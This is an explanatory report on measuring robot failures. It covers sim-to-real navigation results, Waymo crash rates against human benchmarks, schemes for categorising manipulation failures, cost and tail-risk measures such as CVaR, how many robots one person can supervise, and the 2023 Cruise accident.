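Newer systems that follow instructions in everyday language, such as "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink", still perform worse in the real world than in simulation. Wang and colleagues tested two of them on a wheeled robot in ten places, including a library, a café and a garden, with 100 episodes each. The success rate of an end-to-end system fell from 61% in simulation to 22% on the robot. The success rate of a system that plans waypoints and leaves the driving to separate software fell from 66% to 51%. The end-to-end system collided in 51% of episodes and the waypoint system in 7%.

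The researchers say the comparison is not a clean test of end-to-end learning. The waypoint system also had a 360-degree camera and a laser scanner to help it avoid obstacles, while the end-to-end system had a single forward-facing view. A fairer test would give both systems the same sensors.

The usual success criterion in this kind of test is also generous, since the robot only has to stop within 3 metres of the target. A robot told to stop outside a door can pass by stopping just inside it. When Wang and colleagues also required the robot to be in the place the instruction described, the waypoint system's success rate fell from 51% to 37%.

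*Embodied-Navigator* (2026) reports success rates of 60%, 53% and 49% for three systems on routes averaging about 25 metres, with 100 trials each. The typical error in the difference between two such rates is about 7 percentage points, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat. The team reran a trial only if it confirmed from the logs that a mechanical or equipment fault unrelated to navigation had occurred. This is reasonable for comparing policies, but the resulting rates leave out these faults, which also matter to people who use the robot.

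Some of the most impressive routes have the least evidence about reliability. In *X-Nav Technical Report* (November 2026), a humanoid robot has to walk about 100 metres without a map, from an office lobby, through a door and along a road to a shop. The report covers one run for each of two versions of the policy. Even a single successful run can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that a policy succeeds only 5% of the time.

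### When small errors matter

Despite results like these, navigation robots are in commercial use, while most manipulation robots are still in laboratories. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, argue that navigation tolerates more error. A 10 cm error is acceptable when a robot crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. A navigating robot also doesn't have to control contact forces, and it can usually correct its course with the next camera image, whereas an arm that has knocked the glass over can't undo the mistake so easily.

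They add that navigation transfers more reliably from simulation to reality. The home and office tests support this for systems that plan on a map, but not for end-to-end systems.

A robot can tolerate less error where it has less free space around it, such as in doorways, at kerbs and near people. In Wang and colleagues' tests, all the waypoint system's collisions happened in two places with steps too low for the laser scanner to detect. A robot also needs to move more accurately in the last metre if it has to do something on arrival, such as pick up a cup. If a robot can't determine what to do, stopping is safe in most rooms, but Rivière and Denain note that delivery robots occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road.

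### Robots at work

Robots already deliver restaurant meals, carry supplies through hospitals and inspect underwater pipes, but published failure rates are scarce. For several of these uses, Rivière and Denain infer high reliability because customers keep using the robots. They estimate that underwater vehicles are well over 99% reliable, but note that there are no official figures. Continued use is weak evidence of reliability, because a company can keep a fleet running for years despite frequent failures if a remote operator can fix each one cheaply.

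Company accounts give some idea of how much help robots need. Loki Robotics, which makes cleaning robots, says that its machines worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that a person had to steer them remotely in many unusual situations. Without the number of these situations and the distance travelled, nobody outside the company can calculate an intervention rate. *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, 2026), an account from the farm-robot company Burro, describes sensor interference and changing greenhouse conditions that simulation had not predicted. The account is useful for deciding what to test but doesn't show how often the robots fail.

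### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars are the main exception, because they have travelled far enough for researchers to measure uncommon failures. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The company publishes its crash rates next to an estimate of how often human drivers would crash in the same places:

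| Crashes per million miles | Waymo (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo calculates its intervals with the exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent events that occur at a steady rate. The intervals in the table come from applying that method to the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, about 183, 80 and 3.

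The last row is therefore based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. This is strong evidence for the fleet as a whole, but not for individual cities. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two on average over that distance, so they would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

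For a growing fleet, it is essential to compare crash rates instead of counts. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell. Waymo also recommends measuring crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can correspond to very different reductions in the crash rate. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the rate, while going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter.

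The human benchmark is the weakest part of the comparison. It comes from police records, and people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, but it makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. It also weights the benchmark by where in each city its cars drive, but not by time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night. The error bars do not cover mistakes in these adjustments.

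Other evidence supports this. Waymo's own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), presented the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, covered about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

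The reduction also varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 vehicle-to-vehicle crashes with injuries at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, compared with a benchmark of 169, a reduction of only 48%. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault, so they measure how often people are hurt in crashes involving the cars, not how often the software makes a mistake.

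The record also combines every software version that has driven without a human, so a fault in the newest release might not show up for millions of miles. A crash rate also leaves out what a car does after impact, which was a central issue in the 2023 accident involving Waymo's competitor Cruise.

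## How are robot failures categorised?

A failure rate shows how often a robot fails, but not what its developers should fix. In the energy-bar test, two policies had nearly the same success rate but failed in different ways. Researchers sort failures into categories to capture such differences. They have no standard scheme, so two teams can put the same failure in different categories without either making a mistake.

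### By stage of the task

The simplest schemes record the stage at which a trial failed. To move an object, a robot has to approach, grasp, transport and place it, and it can fail at any of these stages.

Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, trained a policy to steer away from actions that resemble its earlier failures. To see what those failures were, they labelled a random sample from a task that involved stacking. By stage, their counts come out as follows:

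| Stage | What went wrong | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the approach | The arm attempted nothing | 96 | 22.6% |
| Approach | It went for the wrong object | 22 | 5.2% |
| Approach | It reached to the wrong spot | 12 | 2.8% |
| Grasp | The grasp failed | 267 | 63.0% |
| Transport | It let go too early | 16 | 3.8% |
| Transport | It dropped the object | 1 | 0.2% |
| Placement | It put the object in the wrong spot | 8 | 1.9% |
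| Placement | The stack was unstable | 2 | 0.5% |

In 94% of these cases, the arm never held the right object. The exact shares are less certain, because the paper's text refers to 424 attempts within 150 failed episodes, while the table's caption refers to 424 failed episodes. If they are attempts, three misses of the same block count as three failures, which would inflate the share of failed grasps.

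A low failure count at a late stage may also reflect how few trials got that far, rather than how good the policy is at that stage. To work out a failure rate for each stage, developers need to know how many trials reached it, including the successful ones. The rubric for the pancake task provided these numbers.

Grasping was also a weak point on a physical two-armed robot. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, found that two of their four policies moved the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, but then often failed because of a small misalignment, in one task less than a centimetre. They list four common patterns of failure. Bad grasps and badly timed releases each belong to a stage, but drifting off course during a long task and doing the wrong task can happen at any time. In one example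 of doing the wrong task, a robot told to put a sponge in a pot started to wash a dish.

### By level of the system

Washing the dish was a bad choice of task, however well the arm carried it out. To separate such errors from clumsy movements, some researchers sort failures by the level of the system at which they arise. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboFAC*, use three levels, with two types of error at each:

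- **Task planning:** the robot skips a step or handles the wrong object.
- **Motion planning:** the gripper goes to the wrong position or arrives at the wrong angle.
- **Execution control:** the gripper doesn't close far enough, or the robot acts at the wrong time.

Ye and colleagues define each type of failure as a deviation from a correct value. At step $i$, the robot should handle object $b_i$ at time $t_i$, with its gripper at position $p_i$ and orientation $q_i$ and closed to the degree $G_i$. In a position error, the gripper is at $\tilde{p}_i = p_i + \delta p_i$ instead. In a grasping error, the gripper closes too little, so $\tilde{G}_i < G_i$. They knew the correct values because they staged the failures themselves, mostly by inserting errors into a program that controlled a simulated arm. When a policy fails naturally, there is no list of correct values, and many different grasps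 might have worked.

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses only two levels, planning and execution. In a planning error, the list of steps names the wrong object or target, puts steps in the wrong order, leaves one out or includes steps that contradict each other. An execution error is a failure to carry out a step, for example because the gripper misses the object or never closes. This division suits robots in which a language model writes a plan and separate software carries it out, because people can read the plan. Most VLAs don't write a plan, so when a robot picks up the wrong cup, an annotator has to guess from its movements whether the error was in planning or execution.

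*WorldFailBench* (2026) applies the two labels only to visible behaviour and makes no claim about what happened inside the policy. It also has an "indeterminate" label for cases such as a grasp hidden from the camera.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which compares policies on a small robot arm, divides failures in a similar way. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had the fewest semantic failures (errors in understanding the scene or the task), but it still often failed in execution. The comparison leaves out "precision misalignment" as too task-specific. Many engineers would call a misaligned gripper an execution failure, so the result depends partly on the decision to exclude it.

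Large collections of failures are a poor guide to how often each type occurs. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) presents 4,545 failed attempts on a real robot, but a policy controlled the robot in at most 207 of them, and a person steered it in the rest. The proportions in such a collection mostly reflect what its makers chose to record. Pacaud and colleagues also staged their failures, but they checked them against natural ones. They ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures from each and found a similar mix of types.

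### By origin

Older research on field robots sorted failures by their source. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) distinguishes physical failures from human ones. Most of the physical failures came from the control system or the effectors, which are the parts that move the robot or act on objects. Human failures are either slips, such as an operator pushing the wrong lever when trying to drive forward, or mistakes, such as choosing to drive into a gap that is too narrow. Slips were more common.

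These categories come from heavy use outside the laboratory. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on 10 studies of 15 models of ground vehicle, including robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) reports that robots in rescue and military use averaged only 6 to 20 hours between failures.

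A learned policy fits this scheme badly. If every motor works and the operator makes no error, but the policy outputs a bad movement, the nearest category is the control system. Nearly every failure in a typical policy test would go there, so the category doesn't help tell them apart. Where a failure originates still matters once a robot is at work, because retraining the policy won't fix a loose cable.

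### By the change that provoked the failure

Policies often fail because something differs from their training data. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) introduces a scheme called STAR-Gen, which sorts such differences by whether they alter the images the policy receives, the meaning of the instruction, the movement the task requires, or some combination of these. This gives $2^3 - 1 = 7$ categories. For example, a new tablecloth alters only the images, while moving a cup alters both the images and the required movement.

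The seven categories cover every combination, but STAR-Gen also divides them into finer types of change, and its creators acknowledge that these are subjective.

STAR-Gen classifies test conditions instead of failures. A single failed trial can't show that a change caused the failure, so testers have to compare failure rates with and without the change. Zhang and colleagues did this with ACT, a small policy trained separately for each task. With familiar objects in familiar places, it failed in 51.7% of trials. When they placed the objects at random, it failed in 82.2%. The difference of 30.5 points suggests that the new positions account for about 37% of the failures in the second test, but testers can't identify which ones. When the objects were also unfamiliar, ACT failed in 94.5% of trials. The same two changes affected Physical Intelligence's π0 much less, raising its failure rate from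 27.7% to 33.2% and then to 41.5%.

### By recoverability and severity

A missed grasp may cost a robot two seconds, or it may knock over a bottle and block the rest of the task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, sort failures by what the robot must do next:

1. It can repeat the same action, because nothing has moved.
2. It must adapt the action, for example by grasping a carton that now lies on its side from a different angle.
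3. It must first restore the object, for example by putting a displaced bowl back where the task needs it.
4. It must first deal with something else, such as an object that now blocks the way.

They collected 2,178 such situations from the failures of six policies on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, then started policies from those situations. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95% to 98% of ordinary trials, depending on the group of tasks, but in only 16% to 33% of trials that began after a failure. On the largest group of tasks, none of the six policies recovered from a failure of the fourth kind.

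The test is harsher than what a robot would face in an ordinary bad moment, because Liu and colleagues also shifted the objects by up to 2 cm and started half of the trials with the gripper closed. But the drop is so large that these changes probably don't explain all of it.

Policies recover poorly partly because they don't reliably check whether an action worked. Liu and colleagues describe a robot that missed a black bowl and then moved its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate, as if it were carrying the bowl. They present this as a recurring pattern but give examples rather than a count of how often it happens.

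*HELM* (2026) gives a rough count for another set of simulated trials. Two annotators studied 83 failed runs of the policy OpenVLA. In 26% of them, the robot carried on with later steps after a failed one and soon failed again. In another 41%, the robot's actions ignored a step it had already completed, such as opening a drawer that was already open. In the remaining 33%, the simulator's check for collisions and reach had flagged the robot's actions. These shares are hard to interpret because they add up to exactly 100%, even though the annotators gave two or more labels to 18% of the runs and counted those runs under each label. The total should be more than 100% unless some runs had no label.

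Whether a robot can recover from a failure doesn't show how serious the failure was. A robot that tips over a bottle has to stand it up again whether the bottle holds water or acid, but the accident is much worse with acid. *LIBERO-Recover* also counts only situations from which the robot can still complete the task, so it has no category for failures that break something.

In hazard analysis, engineers grade the harm each failure could do, for instance as negligible, marginal, critical or catastrophic, and consider that grade together with how often the failure is likely to happen. Waymo similarly reports separate crash rates for any injury, airbag deployment and serious injury. Carlson's thesis also recorded some consequences of failures. In two of the studies it covers, people could repair about two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another, 94% of failures stopped the robot's work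 until someone repaired it.

### How a failure gets its label

One failure often leads to another, so annotators need a rule for which one to label. Zheng and colleagues chose the earliest meaningful failure. Such a rule is useful because, as Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) explain in *FailSafe*, when an object slips during transport, the root error is often a bad grasp several steps earlier. The rule may partly explain why Zheng and colleagues recorded 267 failed grasps and only one drop. It prevents annotators from counting one error several times, but they have to judge whether the grasp caused the slip.

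Annotators also need to decide what to do when several labels fit. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, gave each failure one primary label by applying a fixed list of rules in order. They used GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to control a simulated arm without training it on the benchmark. It succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes. Of the 63 failures, 25 were premature completions, in which the model signalled that the task was finished before the simulator had registered a success. In another 12, the gripper touched a button by accident, and in 11 it pressed the button too late. The remaining 15 had various causes, such as a target position beyond the arm's reach.

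Of the 25 cases of premature completion, 23 came from a single task, which suggests a problem with that task rather than a general tendency to stop too early. The robot had to move a cube the way a video had shown. If the video showed the robot pushing the cube, the simulator required the gripper to be open at the end. In all 23 cases, the model's last command to the gripper had been to close, and in 11 of them the robot was still holding the stick it had used to push the cube. A success criterion based only on the cube's position might have passed some of these runs. The button failures also all came from a single task. On the other 14 tasks, the model failed only 17 times in 700 episodes.

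Jedlicki and colleagues labelled failures by behaviour and avoided the term "memory failure", even though the benchmark tests memory. In the button task, the model had to stop a moving cube on a specified arrival at a target, such as the second. Each time it failed, its written comments named an arrival, which suggests that it was waiting for a particular one. But the researchers did not compare the comments with the cube's position, so the model may still have miscounted. Zhang and colleagues also found causes hard to identify on their physical robot, because several symptoms often appeared together.

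A good test of a labelling rule is whether two people who apply it separately choose the same labels. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Chance agreement is high when one category dominates. Two people who assigned labels at random, in the proportions that Zheng and colleagues found, would agree about 45% of the time. If they actually agreed on 90% of cases, kappa would be about 0.82.

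The annotators in *HELM* reached an average kappa of 0.81, which is good agreement. Ye and colleagues report 0.86 on a related measure, but it reflects agreement on the quality of the annotations, not on the type of failure. Zheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model suggest labels, which people then reviewed. This saves time but provides weaker evidence than two independent judgements, because a reviewer who has already seen a plausible label may accept it too easily.

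### Finding categories in deployment logs

A company with thousands of recorded failures may not know in advance which categories it needs. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, let AI models propose them. Their method starts from recordings in which the moment of failure is already known, and has four steps:

1. A program starts at the frame that shows the failure and works backwards and forwards, keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept.
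2. A vision-language model looks at these frames and writes an explanation of the failure.
3. A language model groups the explanations into categories several times, using differently worded prompts, and merges the results into one list.
4. The model assigns each failure to the categories that fit best, or marks it as an outlier.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on recordings of kitchen tasks that experts had already sorted into eight categories. The method's list covered all eight. When it assigned individual failures to categories, its F1 score was 85.5%, where 100% means no missing or wrong assignments. A simpler method, which matched each explanation to the category with the most similar text, scored 32.4%.

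The explanations were less accurate. They agreed with the experts' in 76% of 100 simulated cases but 57% of 30 real ones. With so few real cases, the true figure for them could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%. A language model judged whether the explanations agreed and whether the categories matched, so its mistakes could have shifted the scores in either direction. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

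The method cannot find a category of failure that has not happened yet, and it will probably class a failure that happened only once as an outlier. Somebody should read the outliers, since a rare failure may be the most serious one in the log.

### One dropped glass

Suppose a household robot whose training data included only short tumblers has to put a wine glass on a shelf. The gripper closes too high, on the rim, and the glass slips out halfway to the shelf and breaks on the floor. The robot continues to the shelf and opens its empty gripper.

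| Scheme | Label for the glass |
|---|---|
| Stage of the task | Grasp, by the rule of the earliest error; transport, by when the glass fell |
| Level, as Ye and colleagues define it | Motion planning (wrong position) |
| Level, as Pacaud and colleagues define it | Execution (imprecise grasp) |
| Origin | Control system, since no part broke and no operator made an error |
| Change in conditions | Visual and behavioural, if the robot can handle tumblers in the same kitchen |
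| Recoverability | None of the four levels, because the robot can't restore the glass |
| Severity | Perhaps marginal in an empty kitchen, but critical if a barefoot child is there |

The two schemes based on levels use similar terms, but the same failure can count as a planning problem under one and an execution problem under the other. Readers therefore can't compare the share of "planning failures" across papers unless the definitions match.

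The table also has no label for what the robot did after the glass fell, when it went to the shelf with an empty gripper. That behaviour may matter more to the owner than how the accident began. A robot that noticed the broken glass could have stopped and warned people to stay away.

### Which scheme to use

The most useful categories for repair point to something an engineer can change, such as the grasp, the camera or the range of glasses in the training data. These categories depend on inferred causes, which may be wrong, but engineers can check them by making the change and running the robot again. For example, Gupta and colleagues studied a simulated indoor robot that often collided with things. Their method found failure categories such as featureless walls and thin objects. Training on 40,000 extra samples from places with those features cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%, while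 the same number of samples from all over the building cut it only to 34%.

Visible behaviour is a better basis than suspected causes for categorising failures when comparing two policies, because a guess about causes could favour one of them. The testers should fix the categories before the trials, include an "indeterminate" label and have someone who doesn't know which policy was running assign the labels. Categories based on the stage of the task or a list of subgoals work well. STAR-Gen is useful earlier, when the testers decide which conditions to include.

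Risk assessment requires categorising failures by severity, and no other scheme can replace this. Zheng and colleagues counted 267 failed grasps for every drop. If a failed grasp wastes two seconds and a drop breaks a glass, one drop could easily do more harm than 267 failed grasps.

None of the 2025 and 2026 schemes described here grades failures by the harm they cause, perhaps partly because most tests use blocks, sponges and plastic bowls, so a drop in the laboratory does no more harm than a missed grasp. Gupta and colleagues mention formal safety analysis only as future work, while Liu and colleagues cite a separate benchmark, *LIBERO-Safety*, that concentrates on safety-critical failures. Testers could still record what each failure damaged and the worst harm it could plausibly have caused where the robot is meant to work.

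## Why can an average success rate mislead when failures are rare and costly?

A success rate gives every failure the same weight, whether the robot drops a sponge or breaks a windscreen. To choose between policies, an owner also needs to know what each kind of failure costs. If failures of kind $k$ have probability $p_k$ per trial and cost $c_k$ each, the expected cost of a trial is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_k p_k c_k.$$

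The costs can include lost time, repairs and compensation. Where nobody can put a price on the harm, evaluators can instead use severity grades such as "marginal" and "critical", though these are less precise.

### A cheap 97% and an expensive 99.5%

Suppose a factory compares two policies for loading parts into a machine. Policy A succeeds 97% of the time, and each failure costs $0.10 in lost time. Policy B succeeds 99.5% of the time, but one in twenty of its failures breaks a $5,000 part, while the rest cost $0.10 each.

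| Per 1,000 trials | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap failures | 30 | 4.75 |
| Broken parts | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expected cost | $3 | about $1,250 |

Policy B fails a sixth as often as policy A but costs about 400 times as much. B would be cheaper only if the part cost less than about $10.

A test of ordinary size would probably miss this. B breaks a part once in 4,000 trials on average, so the chance of seeing no breakage in 200 trials is $0.99975^{200}$, or about 95%. The testers would typically see six failures from A and one from B, and choose B. As DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* puts it, standard testing can spend most of its budget on uneventful scenarios. (DNV is a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment.)

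The other 5% of tests would overestimate the cost. One breakage in 200 trials gives an estimate of $25 per trial, which is 20 times the true figure of $1.25. A test with no breakages rules out only breakage rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence, so the cost could still be as high as $75 per trial.

Rare failures soon occur in a large fleet of robots. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes the software that helps Amazon's Robin arms choose how to pick up packages. The arms sort several million packages a day, so a failure that occurs once in a million packages would happen several times a day.

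### Long tasks

The chance of failure grows with the number of steps in a task, just as it grows with the length of a delivery route. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 50-step task only about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.98% of the time.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the robot gets one attempt at each. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it would finish about 99.5% of the tasks.

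An average over steps also doesn't show when the failures happen. A bad weld on the first of 50 steps may waste one part, but on the last it may ruin 49 steps of finished work. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) also points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

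### Hard conditions

A policy's average over easy and hard tasks may be far from its success rate on either. *ManipScope* (2026) compares twelve policies on 48 manipulation tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 100 trials per task. One policy, DM0.5, succeeded in 58% of trials at the easiest level, 40% at the middle level and 7% at the hardest. Its average over the 48 tasks was 36%, about five times its success rate on the hardest ones. A different policy performed best at each level.

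An average is especially misleading if the robot fails most often in the situations where failure costs most. Suppose 99% of the items in a warehouse are soft toys, which the robot drops 0.5% of the time at a cost of $0.10. The other 1% are glass vases, which it drops 20% of the time at a cost of $50. The overall success rate is 99.3%. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average cost of dropping an item gives an expected loss of about $4 per 1,000 items. The true expected loss is about $100, nearly all of it from vases.

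### Failures that nobody notices

A success rate leaves out failures that the success criterion doesn't check. If the criterion is only whether a box reached the conveyor, a robot passes even if it crushed the box on the way. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of manipulation research, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, that failures in long tasks can be delayed, compounding and only partly observable. An early mistake may have no effect until the robot touches a later object, and unsafe behaviour can persist even when the robot completes its task.

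*ARMBench* (2023), a dataset from Amazon's warehouse picking robots, includes packages that the robots opened or broke and "multi-picks", in which a robot took more than one item at once. Multi-picks were harder for software to detect in images than damaged packages. If a multi-pick goes undetected, a customer could receive somebody else's order, and correcting the mistake would take a return and a second delivery.

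The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more it costs. If a robot that handles one unit a minute starts to seat a connector badly, an inspector who comes two hours later may find 120 faulty units, whereas a check after every unit would have caught the fault on the first one.

*ARMBench* records defects involving goods, not injuries to people, and it covers Amazon's picking systems rather than the general-purpose policies in most recent papers. Kim and colleagues report a shortage of safety benchmarks specific to manipulation, which makes it hard to compare how much harm different policies do.

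### Measuring the tail

An expected cost of $1.25 per trial doesn't show that nearly all of it comes from losses of $5,000 each. Engineers can describe rare large losses with tail-risk measures, which come from finance. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) explains their appeal with the example of a rescue robot that has to cross rubble. If the robot plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable route, but if it plans for the average case, it may take a route with a small chance of ending the mission.

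The simplest tail measure is value at risk. At the 1% level, it is the smallest cost that at least 99% of trials stay within. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst 1% of trials. For a cost $X$ and a tail of size $\beta$, such as 0.01, the formal definition is

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(X) = \min_z \left( z + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(X - z,\, 0)]}{\beta} \right).$$

The value at risk is a threshold $z$ that gives this minimum. The fraction then adds the average amount by which the worst trials exceed that threshold.

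| At the 1% level | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | $0.10 | $0 |
| Conditional value at risk | $0.10 | about $125 |

Value at risk makes B look safer than A because B succeeds in 99.5% of trials, so at least 99% of its trials cost nothing. CVaR accounts for B's rare failures by averaging the cost of the worst 1% of trials. In 100,000 trials of B, the worst 1,000 would include about 25 breakages, 475 cheap failures and 500 successes, with an average cost of $125. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) makes the same general objection to value at risk, that it ignores any outcome rarer than its cut-off, however catastrophic.

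A group of robots can also have a higher value at risk than the sum of its members' values at risk. Suppose each of two robots has a 0.7% chance per day of breaking a $5,000 part, independently of the other. Each has a daily value at risk of zero at the 1% level. But the chance of at least one breakage is 1.4%, so the pair has a value at risk of $5,000. The CVaR of a group can never exceed the sum of its members' CVaRs, and Akella and colleagues give this as one reason CVaR is widely used.

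CVaR is hard to estimate because it depends only on the worst trials, and a test contains few of them. In a 200-trial test, the worst 1% is two trials. The estimate is at most $0.10 if B breaks nothing and at least $2,500 if it breaks a part, so no 200-trial test of B can give an estimate close to the true value of $125.

Statistical theory doesn't remove this difficulty. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) explains that statisticians can limit the error in an estimate of value at risk without restrictive assumptions about the tail. For CVaR, they have to assume that extreme costs are not too common, because an enormous loss missing from the test could change the average. Engineers can sometimes justify such an assumption by limiting what the robot can damage. For example, if nothing within its reach is worth more than $5,000, the material loss from breaking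 one object can't exceed that amount.

Testers can also favour a policy through their choice of costs and tail level. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore recommends fixing the loss function, the tail level and the acceptable risk before anyone looks at the results. The paper concerns software agents in companies, but the same precaution makes sense for robots.

### How many robots can one person tend?

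Even failures that break nothing can take up substantial staff time if a person has to deal with them. A robot that completes one cycle a minute runs 480 cycles in an eight-hour shift, so at 99% success it fails an average of 4.8 times. If each failure takes a person five minutes, including the walk to the robot, one robot takes up about 24 minutes of that person's shift.

If each robot needs $\lambda$ interventions an hour and each intervention takes $\tau$ hours, $N$ robots take up a share $\rho = N\lambda\tau$ of one person's time. This share can't exceed 1, which limits the number of robots:

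| Success rate | Failures per robot per shift | Most robots one person could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24 | 4 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.48 | 200 |

The practical limit is lower, because several robots may fail at once. In a standard queueing model with random failure and repair times, if one person looks after 10 robots with a 99% success rate, a stopped robot waits about 3 minutes on average for help. With 20 robots, the average wait is 14 minutes, and about three robots are stopped at any moment.

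*Reverse to Advance* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to measured data from one robot on four tasks. It estimates that ten such robots would need between 9% and 31% of an operator's time, depending on the task. It also warns that these averages set no upper limit on the number of simultaneous alerts or on how long a robot waits.

An article in The Robot Report, a trade publication, says that one person can supervise 50 or more robots by stepping in only when something unusual happens. If that person is to be busy no more than half the time, 50 robots can each get only 36 seconds of help an hour. At one cycle a minute, this allows one failure in 500 cycles if each failure takes five minutes to fix, or one in 50 if the supervisor can fix it remotely in 30 seconds. The claim is plausible for failures that can be fixed quickly and remotely, but much less so for failures such as dropping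 things on the floor.

Interventions can be very short in an orderly setting. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), one operator looked after three robot cells at once and spent about 10 seconds per trial resetting the scene and scoring the result. These were benchmark trials, and a production line may be harder to reset.

The average intervention time can depend on one bad event. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded the robot time and human time used as a small arm moved a cube between a table and a tray. In two sessions where the robot asked for help after two failures in a row, people stepped in six times, and one 130-second repair accounted for about 60% of all the human time.

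A high success rate may also depend on a lot of human work. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator watched every episode and could take over when the policy failed. The operator and the policy together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, even though the policy's own success rate was low at first. A robot owner who mistook 98% for the policy's own success rate would badly underestimate the cost of paying operators.

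### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi braked hard but ran her over, then stopped. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the taxi did not detect that she was underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

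Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the second movement to software that misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software was supposed to move the car out of traffic after many kinds of collision, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise did not state whether the faulty part was learned or written by hand, so the accident is better evidence about rare failures than about learned policies.

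Cruise's average record looked good before the October accident. In *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*, Cruise estimated that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. These figures refined the company's report on its first million driverless miles. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* put the human rates at 64.9 and 11.76 per million miles, so the comparison implies that Cruise's cars had about 23 collisions in that first million miles, three of them with a meaningful risk of injury. The October accident would add just one collision to a count like this.

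The company estimated that the same fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of driving would have had a 90% to 99% chance of including no such collision. Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a fault this rare would cause a collision every two and a half weeks to six months.

The consequences came quickly. On 24 October, as the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced, the state suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Two days later, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet, and it then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Financial penalties followed:

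- In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, the federal road-safety regulator imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million.
- Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report.
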